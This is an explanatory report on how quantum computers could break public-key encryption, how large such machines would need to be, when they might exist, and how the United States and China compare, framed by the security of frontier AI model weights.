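# Quantum Computing, AI Security and Competition Between States

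## Quantum computers and the encryption they threaten

A quantum computer uses the rules of quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster than an ordinary computer can. Most of the encryption on the internet is secure only because ordinary computers cannot solve some of those problems in any useful time. No existing quantum computer can solve them at the required size either. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, reserves the term "cryptographically relevant quantum computer", or in plainer words a codebreaking quantum computer, for a future machine that could.

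AI companies depend on the same encryption as everyone else. Much of the value of a frontier AI developer (a company or laboratory that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its day) is in its model weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model. A government with a quantum computer that could break this encryption might obtain the weights or read the developer's messages. A rival government that merely believed such a machine existed might hurry its own AI programme and cut safety investment, meaning the money, staff, computing power and time that go into making AI systems safe, including any delay accepted for that purpose. How progress in quantum computing could change AI security and the competition over AI depends on a chain of steps, any of which could fail. The chain begins with what a quantum computer does and which kinds of encryption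 that affects.

### Qubits and interference

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each 0 or 1. A qubit, the quantum counterpart, also gives 0 or 1 when someone reads it. Until then, its state consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. An amplitude is a complex number and can be negative. The square of its size is the probability of reading the corresponding value. When neither amplitude is zero, the qubit is in superposition. A group of n qubits has an amplitude for every possible string of n zeros and ones, or 2ⁿ amplitudes, so fifty qubits have about a quadrillion.

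Reading an equal superposition of all possible answers gives one of them at random, which is no better than guessing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains this in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, and he has argued for years against the idea, found in many accounts, that a quantum computer tries all answers at once. Even NIST (2024), the US standards institute, wrote of a machine able to "sift through a vast number of potential solutions".

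The speed comes from interference. In *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, Grover (1996) compares one quantum operation to a fair coin flip. It turns a 0 into a superposition with amplitudes 1/√2 for 0 and 1/√2 for 1, and a 1 into a superposition with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2. In both cases, a measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. But if the operation is applied twice to a 0, with no measurement in between, the qubit is certain to read 0. Two routes lead to a final 0, and their amplitudes of ½ each add up to 1. Two routes also lead to a final 1, but their amplitudes are ½ and −½, so they cancel. Flipping a real coin a second time leaves it random, because probabilities are never negative and cannot cancel.

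A quantum algorithm arranges many such cancellations, so that the contributions to wrong answers cancel and those to the right answer add up. Its designer must do this without knowing the right answer in advance. Researchers have found large speed-ups only for problems with special mathematical structure. For many other important problems, most experts expect modest help or none.

### Errors and logical qubits

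Interference works only as long as nothing in the surroundings records the state of the qubits. A nearby electric field or a warm object can act as a premature reading and destroy the superposition, a process physicists call decoherence. The operations on the qubits are also imprecise. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026), estimates of codebreaking machines commonly assume an error rate of 0.1% per operation. At that rate, a run of 5,000 operations would have less than a 1% chance of finishing without an error, and codebreaking needs tens of millions of operations.

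The only known remedy is quantum error correction, which spreads the state of one qubit over many. The machine repeatedly measures relations between neighbouring qubits, such as whether two of them agree, without revealing what either one holds. A mismatch points to an error, and the stored state stays intact. The machine cannot back up an unknown quantum state by copying it, and reading the qubits directly would ruin the calculation. The hardware units are called physical qubits, and the reliable qubit that many of them jointly form is called a logical qubit. Adding physical qubits helps only if their error rate is below a certain threshold, because above it the extra hardware introduces more errors than the scheme removes.

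The number of qubits in a press release is a poor guide to a machine's ability to break codes. Żarski and colleagues put today's devices at hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits. Breaking public-key encryption would take one thousand to a few thousand logical qubits, which in current designs would require hundreds of thousands to millions of physical qubits.

### How a secure connection works

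When a browser opens a bank's website, two machines that share no secret have to agree on one while anybody may be listening. They do this with public-key cryptography. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024) describes one method. One party, Alice, generates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and makes the other available. The other party, Bob, uses the public key to produce a secret and an encrypted message, and sends Alice the message. She uses her private key to compute the same secret from it. An eavesdropper who has seen the public key and the message would have to solve a hard mathematical problem to find the secret. Older methods such as RSA and elliptic-curve key exchange differ in their details but also give both sides a session key.

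The session key is then used in a symmetric cipher, which encrypts and decrypts with the same key. This cipher is usually AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, with a key of 128 or 256 bits. Symmetric ciphers are fast, so they are used to encrypt the data itself.

Neither the key exchange nor the cipher proves who is at the other end. An attacker sitting between Alice and Bob could agree on a separate key with each of them, pass their messages along and read everything. Digital signatures prevent this. The bank's server signs part of the opening exchange with a private key only it holds, and the browser checks the signature with the matching public key before it sends anything confidential. Software companies sign their updates the same way, so that a computer can reject a forged one.

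### What Shor's algorithm breaks

An RSA public key contains a very large number, the product of two primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Elliptic-curve methods and the older Diffie–Hellman exchange rely instead on discrete logarithms. Finding one means working out, for example, which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. The answer is the seventh, since 2⁷ is 128, or 11 × 11 + 7. With numbers hundreds of digits long, computing a power is still easy, but recovering the exponent is infeasible for an ordinary computer.

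*Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* describes Shor's fast quantum method for both problems, first presented in 1994. For factoring, he used a known link between a number's factors and the interval at which certain remainders repeat.

The number 15 is small enough to factor by hand using the period. The number 7 shares no factor with 15, and the remainders of its successive powers on division by 15, starting from 7⁰, are 1, 7, 4, 13, and then repeat. The period is 4, so 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50. Neither 48 nor 50 is a multiple of 15, so each must contain one of 15's two prime factors. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5. Some starting numbers fail (14 does), but for a product of two different odd primes a random choice works at least half the time.

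Only the search for the period needs a quantum computer. For the number 15, Shor's algorithm uses a first register of eight qubits, which can hold the numbers 0 to 255, and a second register for the remainders.

1. The machine puts the first register into an equal superposition of all 256 numbers.
2. For each number a in the superposition it computes the remainder of 7ᵃ in the second register. A reading at this point would give one random a with its remainder, which is useless.
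3. It applies a quantum Fourier transform to the first register. Each a now contributes to every possible reading c, and one can picture the contribution as an arrow whose direction depends on a × c ÷ 256. Values of a that lie 4 apart share a remainder, so their arrows combine. If c is a multiple of 64, each step of 4 turns the arrow through whole circles, and all the arrows line up. For any other c they point in evenly spread directions and cancel.
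4. The reading is therefore 0, 64, 128 or 192, each with probability one quarter. Dividing by 256 gives 0, ¼, ½ or ¾.

The fractions ¼ and ¾ have the period, 4, as their denominator. A reading of ½ suggests a period of 2, which a quick check rules out, and trying small multiples of 2, as Shor advised, then leads to 4. A reading of 0 gives no information about the period, so the operator runs the machine again. This example is unusually simple because 4 divides 256 exactly. In general, the readings cluster near the right fractions, and an ordinary computer rounds them. The machine finds the period of the powers, from which the factors can be calculated, without testing any candidate factors.

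Finding a period of 4 by hand takes a minute. For the 617-digit numbers in common RSA keys, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders, and Żarski and colleagues cite an estimate that the best ordinary factoring method would need about 2¹¹² operations to factor such a number. The number of steps in Shor's algorithm grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of digits.

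The same idea solves discrete logarithms. Suppose the secret is the exponent r, and the attacker knows g and the remainder x that gʳ leaves. The quantum computer calculates gᵃ × x⁻ᵇ for a superposition of pairs a and b. Since x stands for gʳ, the result depends only on a − rb, and it repeats whenever b increases by 1 and a by r. Two Fourier transforms extract this pattern, which reveals r. Shor described the method for remainders modulo a prime. Elliptic-curve cryptography replaces multiplication with a rule for adding points on a curve, but the results still repeat, and NIST treats both versions of the problem as vulnerable.

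A codebreaking quantum computer would defeat both the key exchange and the signature. According to GAO, an attacker could then impersonate a legitimate user to get into a system, and could also decrypt traffic copied years earlier, because a recording of the key exchange is enough to recover the session key. An attacker can't forge signatures this way until the machine exists, but can start copying traffic now to decrypt later.

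### Why AES survives

AES has no known period or comparable structure for Shor's algorithm to exploit, so the general quantum attack on it is a search through the keys. Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, finds one marked item among N in about √N steps, where an ordinary search needs N/2 on average. All items start with the same amplitude. Each round flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average. With four items, each amplitude starts at ½. The flip changes the marked item's amplitude to −½, which lowers the average to ¼. The reflection then changes the marked item's amplitude to 1 and the other three to 0, so one round finds the item. When N is larger, each round adds only a little to the marked item's amplitude, so the search takes about √N rounds.

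A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and the square root of that is 2⁶⁴. In this sense Grover's algorithm halves the effective length of a key: AES-256 would keep the strength of a 128-bit key, which is still far out of reach. Nor can a cleverer search do much better, since Grover cites a proof that any quantum search without structure to exploit needs on the order of √N steps. (The same limit matters for the question whether quantum computers would speed up AI.)

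In practice, even the halving overstates the danger. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda points out in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* that the steps of Grover's algorithm have to run one after another. Splitting an ordinary search over 65,536 computers makes it 65,536 times faster, but splitting Grover's search over as many quantum computers makes it only 256 times faster. He estimates that breaking a single AES-128 key within ten years would take about 140 trillion quantum circuits of 724 logical qubits each, all running without interruption. NIST also continues to approve AES-128, although several agencies recommend AES-256 for data that must stay secret for a long time. The two positions differ in how much safety margin they require, and both assume that nobody finds a new weakness in AES itself.

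However, a strong cipher does not protect data if the key exchange is weak. If two machines agree on an AES-256 key by an elliptic-curve method, an attacker who can run Shor's algorithm can recover the key without attacking the cipher.

### Post-quantum cryptography and quantum key distribution

The main defence is to replace the vulnerable public-key methods. In August 2024, after an eight-year process that drew 82 candidate algorithms, NIST published its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography. ML-KEM, which Alice and Bob used above to exchange a key, relies on the difficulty of solving large systems of equations with small errors mixed in. ML-DSA is the main standard for signatures. SLH-DSA, also for signatures, uses different mathematics and is a backup in case ML-DSA proves vulnerable.

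| Part of the connection | Common methods today | Best-known quantum attack | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key exchange | RSA, Diffie–Hellman, elliptic curves | Shor's algorithm recovers the session key | ML-KEM |
| Encryption of the data | AES-128, AES-256 | Grover's algorithm, with a square-root speed-up at best | None needed |
| Signature | RSA, elliptic curves | Shor's algorithm recovers the signing key | ML-DSA, SLH-DSA |

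NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography* stresses that post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary chips and needs no quantum hardware. Cryptographers know of no efficient attack on the three standards, using either quantum or ordinary computers, but they have not proved that none exists. This is one reason NIST is interested in cryptographic agility, the ability to replace one algorithm without rebuilding the system around it.

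Quantum key distribution is a different technology with a similar name. Two endpoints exchange quantum states, usually of light, over a dedicated channel and derive a shared key from them. An eavesdropper who measures the states disturbs them, which the endpoints can detect. The method can replace other forms of key exchange but does not provide signatures, so the endpoints still need another way to authenticate each other. Żarski and colleagues report that several national security agencies consider it suitable only for niche uses. The agencies cite its limited range, its reliance on trusted relay stations and the difficulty of evaluating real equipment, and they recommend post-quantum cryptography as the main approach. Quantum key distribution does not require a quantum computer, so a country can build a large network of these links without getting any closer to a quantum computer that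 can break encryption.

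## What size of machine would break today's encryption, and when

Shor's algorithm threatens a key only if a machine can run it from beginning to end without an uncorrected error. That depends on how many logical qubits the machine has, how many operations it can perform on them, how rarely those operations fail and how long the run takes. For one common type of key, published estimates of the physical qubits needed to break it fell from 20 million in 2019 to under 23,000 in October 2026, but the two figures assume very different hardware.

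### What a codebreaking machine must do

Researchers usually estimate the computing resources needed to break a 2,048-bit RSA key or a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. The elliptic-curve key is easier for a quantum computer to break because the numbers involved are much shorter.

Both attacks consist mostly of arithmetic, and the most demanding operation is the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. It does the job of an AND circuit on an ordinary chip. Error-correcting codes handle many simpler operations with little extra work, but for a Toffoli gate the machine must first prepare extra qubits in special "magic states" in a separate part of the processor. Researchers therefore measure the length of each attack by the number of Toffoli gates it uses.

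In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, estimate that breaking one elliptic-curve key takes 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. Breaking RSA-2048 takes slightly more qubits and many more gates. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) estimate 1,433 logical qubits and about 760 million Toffoli gates per run, and they expect an attacker to need nearly ten runs.

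A longer run requires a more reliable machine. Google's version takes 23 minutes, with a round of error correction every microsecond, or about 1.4 billion rounds. To have a 90% chance of finishing without an uncorrected error, the machine as a whole must average no more than about one such error in 13 billion rounds.

To break today's encryption, a quantum computer would need roughly 1,200 logical qubits and the ability to perform about 100 million Toffoli gates before the key loses its value, with a good chance of no uncorrected error. For RSA-2048, the number of gates rises to several billion. The time available depends on the attacker's purpose. A recorded message may still be valuable after a year, whereas a thief who wants to redirect a Bitcoin payment has about ten minutes. These figures describe the best known attacks, not a fixed minimum. One published circuit needs only 1,100 logical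 qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates.

A machine can beat supercomputers on a benchmark and still be far from breaking today's encryption, because without error correction it can execute only thousands of operations. Some useful scientific work needs a smaller machine than codebreaking does. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) applies one design to both tasks. Finding the lowest energy of a standard model of electrons in a solid would take 58,000 physical qubits and one to four minutes per run, while factoring an RSA-2048 key would take nearly 100,000 and a month. A company could therefore sell a valuable machine for materials research that could not break RSA-2048.

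### Google's estimate step by step

Google's estimate assumes superconducting qubits, which are small electrical circuits on a chip cooled to near absolute zero. It also assumes that each qubit interacts only with its neighbours on a flat grid and that 0.1% of operations fail. Under these assumptions, Babbush and colleagues calculate that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough, or a little over 400 for each of the 1,200 logical qubits.

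The error correction uses the surface code, in which a square patch of the grid holds one logical qubit. A patch takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits, where d is the code distance. With a larger d, more errors have to occur at once to corrupt the logical qubit. At a distance of 25, for example, a patch takes 1,249 physical qubits, so 1,200 patches would take about 1.5 million. Google's researchers save space by packing idle logical qubits into denser blocks. Making magic states fast enough adds only about 25,000 physical qubits.

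The running time depends mainly on the control system, an ordinary computer that reads measurements, works out which errors have occurred and chooses the next operation. Babbush and colleagues allow 10 microseconds for this. Ninety million gates at 10 microseconds each take 15 minutes, and adding 50% for other delays brings the total to about 23 minutes. A second version of the circuit, with 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates, takes 18 minutes. Half of the calculation does not depend on the victim's key, so an attacker could do that half in advance and finish 9 to 12 minutes after seeing the key.

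Google withheld the circuits, which affects what rivals can know about each other, but it published a cryptographic proof that it has them. According to Żarski and colleagues, an independent researcher openly published a construction that needs comparable resources in June 2026. The numbers of logical qubits and gates are therefore well supported. The number of physical qubits is less certain, because it assumes that half a million qubits would work together as well as the much smaller numbers on today's chips do.

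### How the estimates fell

Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that a machine would need 20 million physical qubits, using the same hardware assumptions as Google's researchers in 2026. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, kept those assumptions and cut the number to just under 900,000, but the run grew from eight hours to just under a week.

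Most of that reduction came from better arithmetic. Earlier methods needed at least about 3,000 logical qubits to factor a 2,048-bit number, and the 2019 design used about 6,190. In 2024 the cryptographers Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to avoid storing the long numbers. Any number below 105 can be recovered from its remainders on division by 3, 5 and 7. In the same way, a quantum computer can replace the long numbers in Shor's algorithm with remainders on division by thousands of small primes, work through these one at a time, and add up only the leading digits of the result. The total is slightly inexact, but accurate enough to reveal the period. Their method needed 2 trillion Toffoli gates, against 3 billion in the 2019 design. Gidney reduced the number of gates more than a hundredfold and needed 1,399 logical qubits.

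The lower estimates from 2026 are also based on different hardware. Webster and colleagues, at the Sydney company Iceberg Quantum, replace the surface code with quantum low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes. One block holds many logical qubits, so each logical qubit needs fewer physical qubits, but the code requires connections between qubits that are not neighbours. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of them at the French company Alice & Bob, combine an LDPC code with cat qubits, a kind of superconducting qubit that resists one of the two basic types of error.

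Estimates for elliptic curves fell at the same time. Google's figure of under 500,000 qubits is nearly twenty times lower than an earlier estimate of 9 million for photonic hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the company Oratomic and the California Institute of Technology, describes a machine that uses neutral atoms, which laser beams hold in place and move around. *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026), from the company IonQ, describes one that uses trapped ions, which are electrically charged atoms. *Performance Analysis of a Repetition Cat Code Architecture* (2023) estimated that a machine using cat qubits would need 126,133 of them and nine hours. The newer cat-qubit design needs 29,588 and about an hour.

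| Key | Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Assumed errors per operation | Assumed time per round of error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million superconducting | 8 hours | 0.1% | 1 microsecond |
| RSA-2048 | Gidney, 2025 | 897,864 superconducting | Under a week | 0.1% | 1 microsecond |
| RSA-2048 | Webster and colleagues, 2026 | Under 100,000, with long-range connections | About a month | 0.1% | 1 microsecond |
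| RSA-2048 | Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 102,000 neutral atoms | 97 days | About 0.1% | 1 millisecond |
| RSA-2048 | Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 22,593 cat qubits | 3.14 days | 0.05% phase flips, no bit flips | 1 microsecond |
| 256-bit curve | Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | Under 500,000 superconducting | 18 to 23 minutes | 0.1% | 1 microsecond |
| 256-bit curve | Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 11,961 neutral atoms | 264 days | 0.07% | 1 millisecond |
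| 256-bit curve | Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 26,000 neutral atoms | 10 days | About 0.1% | 1 millisecond |
| 256-bit curve | Häner and colleagues, 2026 | 19,397 trapped ions | 25.7 days per attempt | 0.01% | About 5 milliseconds |
| 256-bit curve | Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 29,588 cat qubits | 62 minutes | 0.05% phase flips, no bit flips | 1 microsecond |

Many of these researchers work for companies that build the type of hardware their estimates assume, and they may lean towards assumptions that favour it. The estimates also differ in how much of the computation they model in detail, so a difference of a few thousand qubits between two rows means little.

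### What the smaller machines give up

The estimate for neutral atoms shows most clearly how a designer can trade qubits for time. A machine with 11,961 atoms performs its Toffoli gates one after another. Each gate takes about 250 rounds of error correction, or a quarter of a second, so 90 million gates take 264 days. The smallest version has 9,739 atoms and, by the same formula, would need about two and a half years. The title of Cain and colleagues' paper mentions "10,000 qubits" and its abstract a "few days", but the two figures describe different machines. Finishing in ten days would require 26,000 atoms and the ability to perform up to 130 Toffoli gates at once, and the paper calls that estimate preliminary. A machine of about 13,000 atoms would take decades to break RSA-2048.

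Quantum computers built from neutral atoms or ions are slow because they have to move the particles and because reading them takes time. Babbush and colleagues estimate that the basic operations of these "slow-clock" machines are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those of "fast-clock" machines, which use superconducting, photonic or silicon qubits. The design by Webster and colleagues needs fewer than 100,000 physical qubits to factor an RSA-2048 key in a month if a round of error correction takes a microsecond. If a round takes a millisecond, it needs 9.5 million qubits to finish in the same time, or 2.7 million if its operations are ten times more accurate. A slow machine could still decrypt recorded traffic, though its speed would limit the number of keys it could break in a year.

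Long-range connections are also harder to make on superconducting chips, because the wiring is fixed, whereas atoms can move next to each other when they need to interact. Babbush and colleagues object that the Pinnacle design would connect each qubit to ten others, in a pattern that does not fit on a flat surface. They add that its codes have not been extensively simulated and lack an efficient way to decode errors. They think a flat chip with half a million qubits is better understood and probably easier to build than a smaller one with such wiring. Babbush works at Google, which has been developing flat chips for years and so has a stake in the comparison, but nobody has yet shown even seven long-range connections per qubit on a superconducting device.

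The cat-qubit estimate depends on the quality of each qubit. A qubit can suffer a bit flip, which swaps the amplitudes of 0 and 1, or a phase flip, which reverses the sign of one of them. A cat qubit stores its state in an electromagnetic field. Adding photons to the field makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only in proportion to the number of photons. If bit flips are rare enough to ignore, the error-correcting code has to correct only phase flips and needs far fewer physical qubits.

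To ignore bit flips, Pappalardo and colleagues assume that each qubit suffers one about once in 100 years. Even then, 22,593 qubits working for 7.84 hours would produce about one flip in every five runs. Bit-flip lifetimes measured so far fall far short of even the two months that would be enough for a smaller test problem in the same paper. If the lifetime were only an hour, an extra layer of error correction would raise the estimate to about 45,000 qubits. So the 100-year assumption roughly halves the number of qubits, and most of the saving over Gidney's 900,000 comes from other parts of the design.

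IonQ's estimate is more detailed than most, because Häner and colleagues scheduled the logical measurements of the whole attack and allowed for moving and losing ions. It also depends heavily on the assumed error rate of 0.01%. *IonQ Compiles Shor's Attack on secp256k1 Down to 19,397 Ions*, an analysis published on a specialist website in September 2026, notes that IonQ has demonstrated that rate only on two ions. At 0.015%, according to the IonQ paper's own cautious formula, memory failures alone would ruin 89% of runs. The 25.7 days are for a single attempt, which succeeds 63% of the time on the paper's optimistic estimate and 41% on its proven lower bound, so breaking one key would take between 41 and 63 days on average.

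According to the same analysis, IonQ's circuits exploit the special form of a prime in secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses. Many web connections use a different curve, P-256. In the open circuits of June 2026, a general curve requires 84 million Toffoli gates and secp256k1 requires 58 million, so a machine barely able to break a Bitcoin key might need to run about 45% more gates to break a key on another curve.

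### The hardware of late 2026

Quantinuum's trapped-ion computer Helios has 98 qubits, and IBM's superconducting Nighthawk has 120. Neutral-atom machines have more qubits. Cain and colleagues cite an experiment that ran error-corrected operations on up to 500 atoms, with error rates at half the error-correction threshold. Another group trapped 6,100 atoms but did not compute with them. A third made 360,000 laser traps without putting atoms in them.

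Each experiment demonstrates part of a codebreaking machine, but nobody has combined the parts. The lasers for accurate operations have so far covered only a few hundred atoms. A round of error correction took several milliseconds in the 500-atom experiment, while the estimate is based on one millisecond. Cain and colleagues believe the parts are compatible but expect integrating them to take substantial work.

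IonQ has published the most ambitious timetable. Its current commercial machines have about 100 qubits, and it plans to deliver a 256-qubit system in 2027. It also promises a system with 10,000 physical qubits that year and one with 20,000 physical and 1,600 logical qubits in 2028. In *We Just Published the First Full-Stack Blueprint for Breaking 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Signatures* (2026), IonQ says its codebreaking design matches the scale of the 2028 machine.

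IonQ's 2028 plan matches the codebreaking design in number of qubits, but the company could deliver everything it has promised for that year and still not have a codebreaking machine. As *IonQ Compiles Shor's Attack on secp256k1 Down to 19,397 Ions* points out, IonQ promises a logical error rate below one in ten million for 2028 without explaining what that figure measures. The codebreaking design assumes about one error in 100 billion per round in each block of memory. It also assumes a single continuous device, whereas IonQ has described its 2028 system as two connected chips.

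A smaller demonstration could show that all the parts work together. Pappalardo and colleagues propose solving a 512-bit discrete logarithm, which ordinary computers can already do. This would take 21 minutes on 208 logical qubits, or about 6,700 cat qubits. Babbush and colleagues doubt that such tests would give much warning. They expect progress to come in jumps, as engineers overcome one obstacle to scaling after another. A team that had overcome all of them might go from breaking a 32-bit elliptic-curve key to breaking a 256-bit one very quickly.

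### When such a machine might exist

In its October 2026 report, GAO writes that most industry experts expect a codebreaking quantum computer, possibly as soon as the 2030s, and that some predict one within 10 to 20 years. The report includes predictions from 32 quantum experts, but these date from December 2024, before Gidney's paper and all the 2026 estimates. GAO completed the original, non-public version of the report in September 2025. The report's predicted dates may therefore be somewhat late, although a lower estimate of the machine size needed does not make hardware improve faster.

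GAO attributes the wide range of forecasts partly to uncertainty about how fast the number of qubits will grow and how many an attack will need. A rough calculation shows how much the number needed matters. Going from 500 qubits to 500,000 takes ten doublings, while going from 500 to 20,000 takes a little over five. If the number doubled every year, the larger machine would arrive in 2036 and the smaller one in about 2032. If it doubled every two years, the dates would be 2046 and 2037. Babbush and colleagues would object that counting qubits is a poor measure of progress. The calculation also ignores error rates, which may be harder to improve than the number of qubits.

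Companies that build quantum computers give earlier dates. IonQ's chief executive, Niccolo de Masi, says a codebreaking machine is now due in the 2020s rather than the 2030s. IonQ also sells post-quantum cryptography and equipment for quantum key distribution, and it published its estimate on the day of its investor conference. Alice & Bob expects hardware to improve enough, and requirements to fall enough, for a codebreaking machine in the early 2030s, according to the press release in Rehman (2026), *Alice & Bob Estimates 22,593 Qubits to Break RSA-2048*. To meet a date in the 2020s, IonQ would have to increase its number of qubits about 200-fold in two years while keeping an error rate that it has shown only on a pair of ions. The early 2030s are more plausible, but would still require several undemonstrated technologies to work together on the first or second try.

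Further theoretical reductions in the machine's requirements may not bring the date much closer. Cain and colleagues think better codes could halve the number of atoms again, but much larger reductions would need better algorithms and more accurate hardware. They see more room to shorten the running time, perhaps eventually to hours or minutes. Researchers continue to improve the circuits, partly with the help of AI.

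Some sceptics doubt that the machine will ever work. The mathematician Gil Kalai has long argued that noise in quantum devices will prevent error correction from succeeding at scale. Experiments with superconducting qubits and neutral atoms have since pushed error rates below the threshold, which counts against the strongest form of his argument. But those experiments used at most a few hundred physical qubits, and the estimates rely on simple models of how errors occur. IonQ's estimate, for example, treats the main causes of failure as independent and leaves out any drift in the hardware over 26 days. If errors in a large machine tend to occur together, it will need more physical qubits than any of these estimates allow, and it will arrive later.

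## Which government is likely to have one first

A government can be the first to have a codebreaking quantum computer in at least four ways. A laboratory or company on its territory may build the first machine. The government may be the first to get access to a machine that a company has built, at home or abroad. It may be the first to use one in secret. Or it may be the first to have enough machines to decrypt large amounts of foreign traffic.

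Four states could each be first at something different, as in this invented example. A French company completes the first working machine in January 2034, but the French government has no contract to use it. The US Department of Energy reserved time on the machine two years earlier, so the United States becomes the first government able to break a key when the department's staff log in that March. In June a Chinese state laboratory finishes its own machine and starts decrypting recorded diplomatic messages without announcing it. Both machines are slow and break a handful of keys a year. By 2037 Japanese manufacturers have learned to build a much faster design in quantity, and the Japanese government, with thirty of these machines, can break more keys in a day than anyone else has in three years.

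The number of machines a government needs depends heavily on their type. At estimated speeds, one machine of Google's superconducting design, running without pause, could break about 23,000 elliptic-curve keys a year, while one of IonQ's trapped-ion design could break six to nine. If a state got a trapped-ion machine two years before its rival got a superconducting one, the rival could break more keys on its first day of operation than the first state had in those two years.

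### Processors and error correction

National comparisons often cover "quantum technology" as a whole, including sensors and communication networks, but only the computers can break encryption. The United States leads China in most types of quantum computing hardware, though only narrowly in superconducting machines. Federici (2025), in *Vying for Quantum Supremacy*, a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, considers the two countries close to parity in that type. China's Zuchongzhi-3 has 105 qubits, the same number as Google's Willow. China's neutral-atom machine Hanyuan-1 has 100 qubits, while one from the American company Atom Computing has 1,180. Quantinuum and Microsoft have made 12 logical qubits from trapped ions. China leads in boson sampling, a kind of computing with light that beats supercomputers at a very narrow task, but the machines that do it cannot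 run Shor's algorithm.

The ranking was similar in July 2021, when the American research institute RAND (2022) stopped collecting data for its own comparison. RAND judged that the US clearly led in trapped ions, and that the US and China were roughly level in superconducting qubits if Chinese claims then awaiting peer review held up.

Two quantum computers with the same number of qubits can differ greatly in quality. Brian Siegelwax, who has tested more than a hundred quantum platforms and tools for his newsletter, tried the 72-qubit Wukong, from the Chinese company Origin Quantum, in early 2024. He told The Wire China (2025) that it had higher error rates than other systems and that its qubits were less well connected. Wukong is a commercial machine open to the public, though, and China's best laboratory devices may be better. Most of the results that Chinese groups report have not been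 independently replicated, according to Federici.

The evidence for an American lead in error correction, which matters most for codebreaking, is indirect. The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Still Leads in Quantum Technology, But China is Closing the Gap* (2026) reports a finding by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, that American researchers and companies dominate both the highly cited papers and the influential patents on the subject. In quantum computing as a whole, the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) attributes 34% of top-cited papers to the United States, 16% to China and 4% to Germany. Citations show whose past work other researchers found useful, but they don't show who can assemble half a million qubits. *China's Quantum Computing Hardware*, published on the consultant's website PostQuantum, puts China about a year behind on the published record and argues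 that the real gap may be narrower or already closed.

American companies are also trying more approaches. They are working on superconducting, neutral-atom, trapped-ion and photonic machines, and Microsoft is pursuing a fifth type based on topological qubits, which nobody had demonstrated when RAND made its comparison. Nobody knows which type will reach the required size, so trying more of them improves the chance that one succeeds. But Federici points out that each type needs its own hardware, software and specialists, so a breakthrough in one may not help the others.

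### China's laboratories and companies

China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 ranked quantum information second among frontier technologies, behind artificial intelligence and ahead of semiconductors, according to MERICS (2024), a German institute that studies China. The government had already made quantum communication and computing a "megaproject" in 2016, a status that brings long-term research money. The Jamestown Foundation (2026) reports that more recent policy documents are more concrete and often call for buying hardware with clear specifications. At least 12 provinces now have their own quantum plans.

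The leading centre is Hefei, in Anhui province, home to the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) and a national laboratory under the physicist Pan Jianwei. USTC researchers built the Zuchongzhi processors. They also founded QuantumCTek, which began with communication equipment and now helps to build quantum computers. Origin Quantum, nearby, also grew out of state research, and its investors are mostly state-owned. The Jamestown Foundation attributes part of Hefei's success to Pan and his university starting the work well before Beijing endorsed it.

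Private companies play a much smaller part in China than in the United States. Alibaba and Baidu closed their quantum laboratories, reportedly under government pressure to centralise the work. Federici cites a 2025 list of the top 80 quantum computing firms, only two of which were Chinese. A few large state laboratories can concentrate staff and equipment on one design, but this leaves fewer alternatives if that design fails.

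China and the United States both depend on scientists who have worked abroad or with foreigners. Pan took his doctorate in Vienna and did research in Heidelberg before he returned to China in 2008. He reportedly can no longer travel overseas, and MERICS writes that Chinese institutions hold the passports of "strategic scientists" and release them only under strict conditions. RAND found that about half of American quantum publications had foreign co-authors, so the United States would lose expertise too if it tightened its borders.

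### The figure of 15 billion dollars

Many reports put Chinese state funding for quantum technology at about $15 billion. The number comes from the consultancy McKinsey, whose *Betting big on quantum* gives $15.3 billion for China, $7.2 billion for EU governments and $1.9 billion for the United States. PostQuantum's *The $15.3 Billion Number That Everyone Cites and Nobody Can Verify* traces how the Chinese figure spread. McKinsey added up announced investments, not money spent, and has never published its method for the Chinese total. Later reports cite McKinsey or each other, so they are not independent evidence for the figure.

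The reported cost of the national laboratory in Hefei is one likely source of error in McKinsey's total. Some reports put the cost at $10 billion, but the provincial government announced less than $1 billion for the first phase. RAND's researchers suspected a translation error. Chinese groups large numbers in units of ten thousand and a hundred million, so it is easy to add a zero when converting them. If McKinsey's total includes the larger figure, the corrected total would be about $6 billion.

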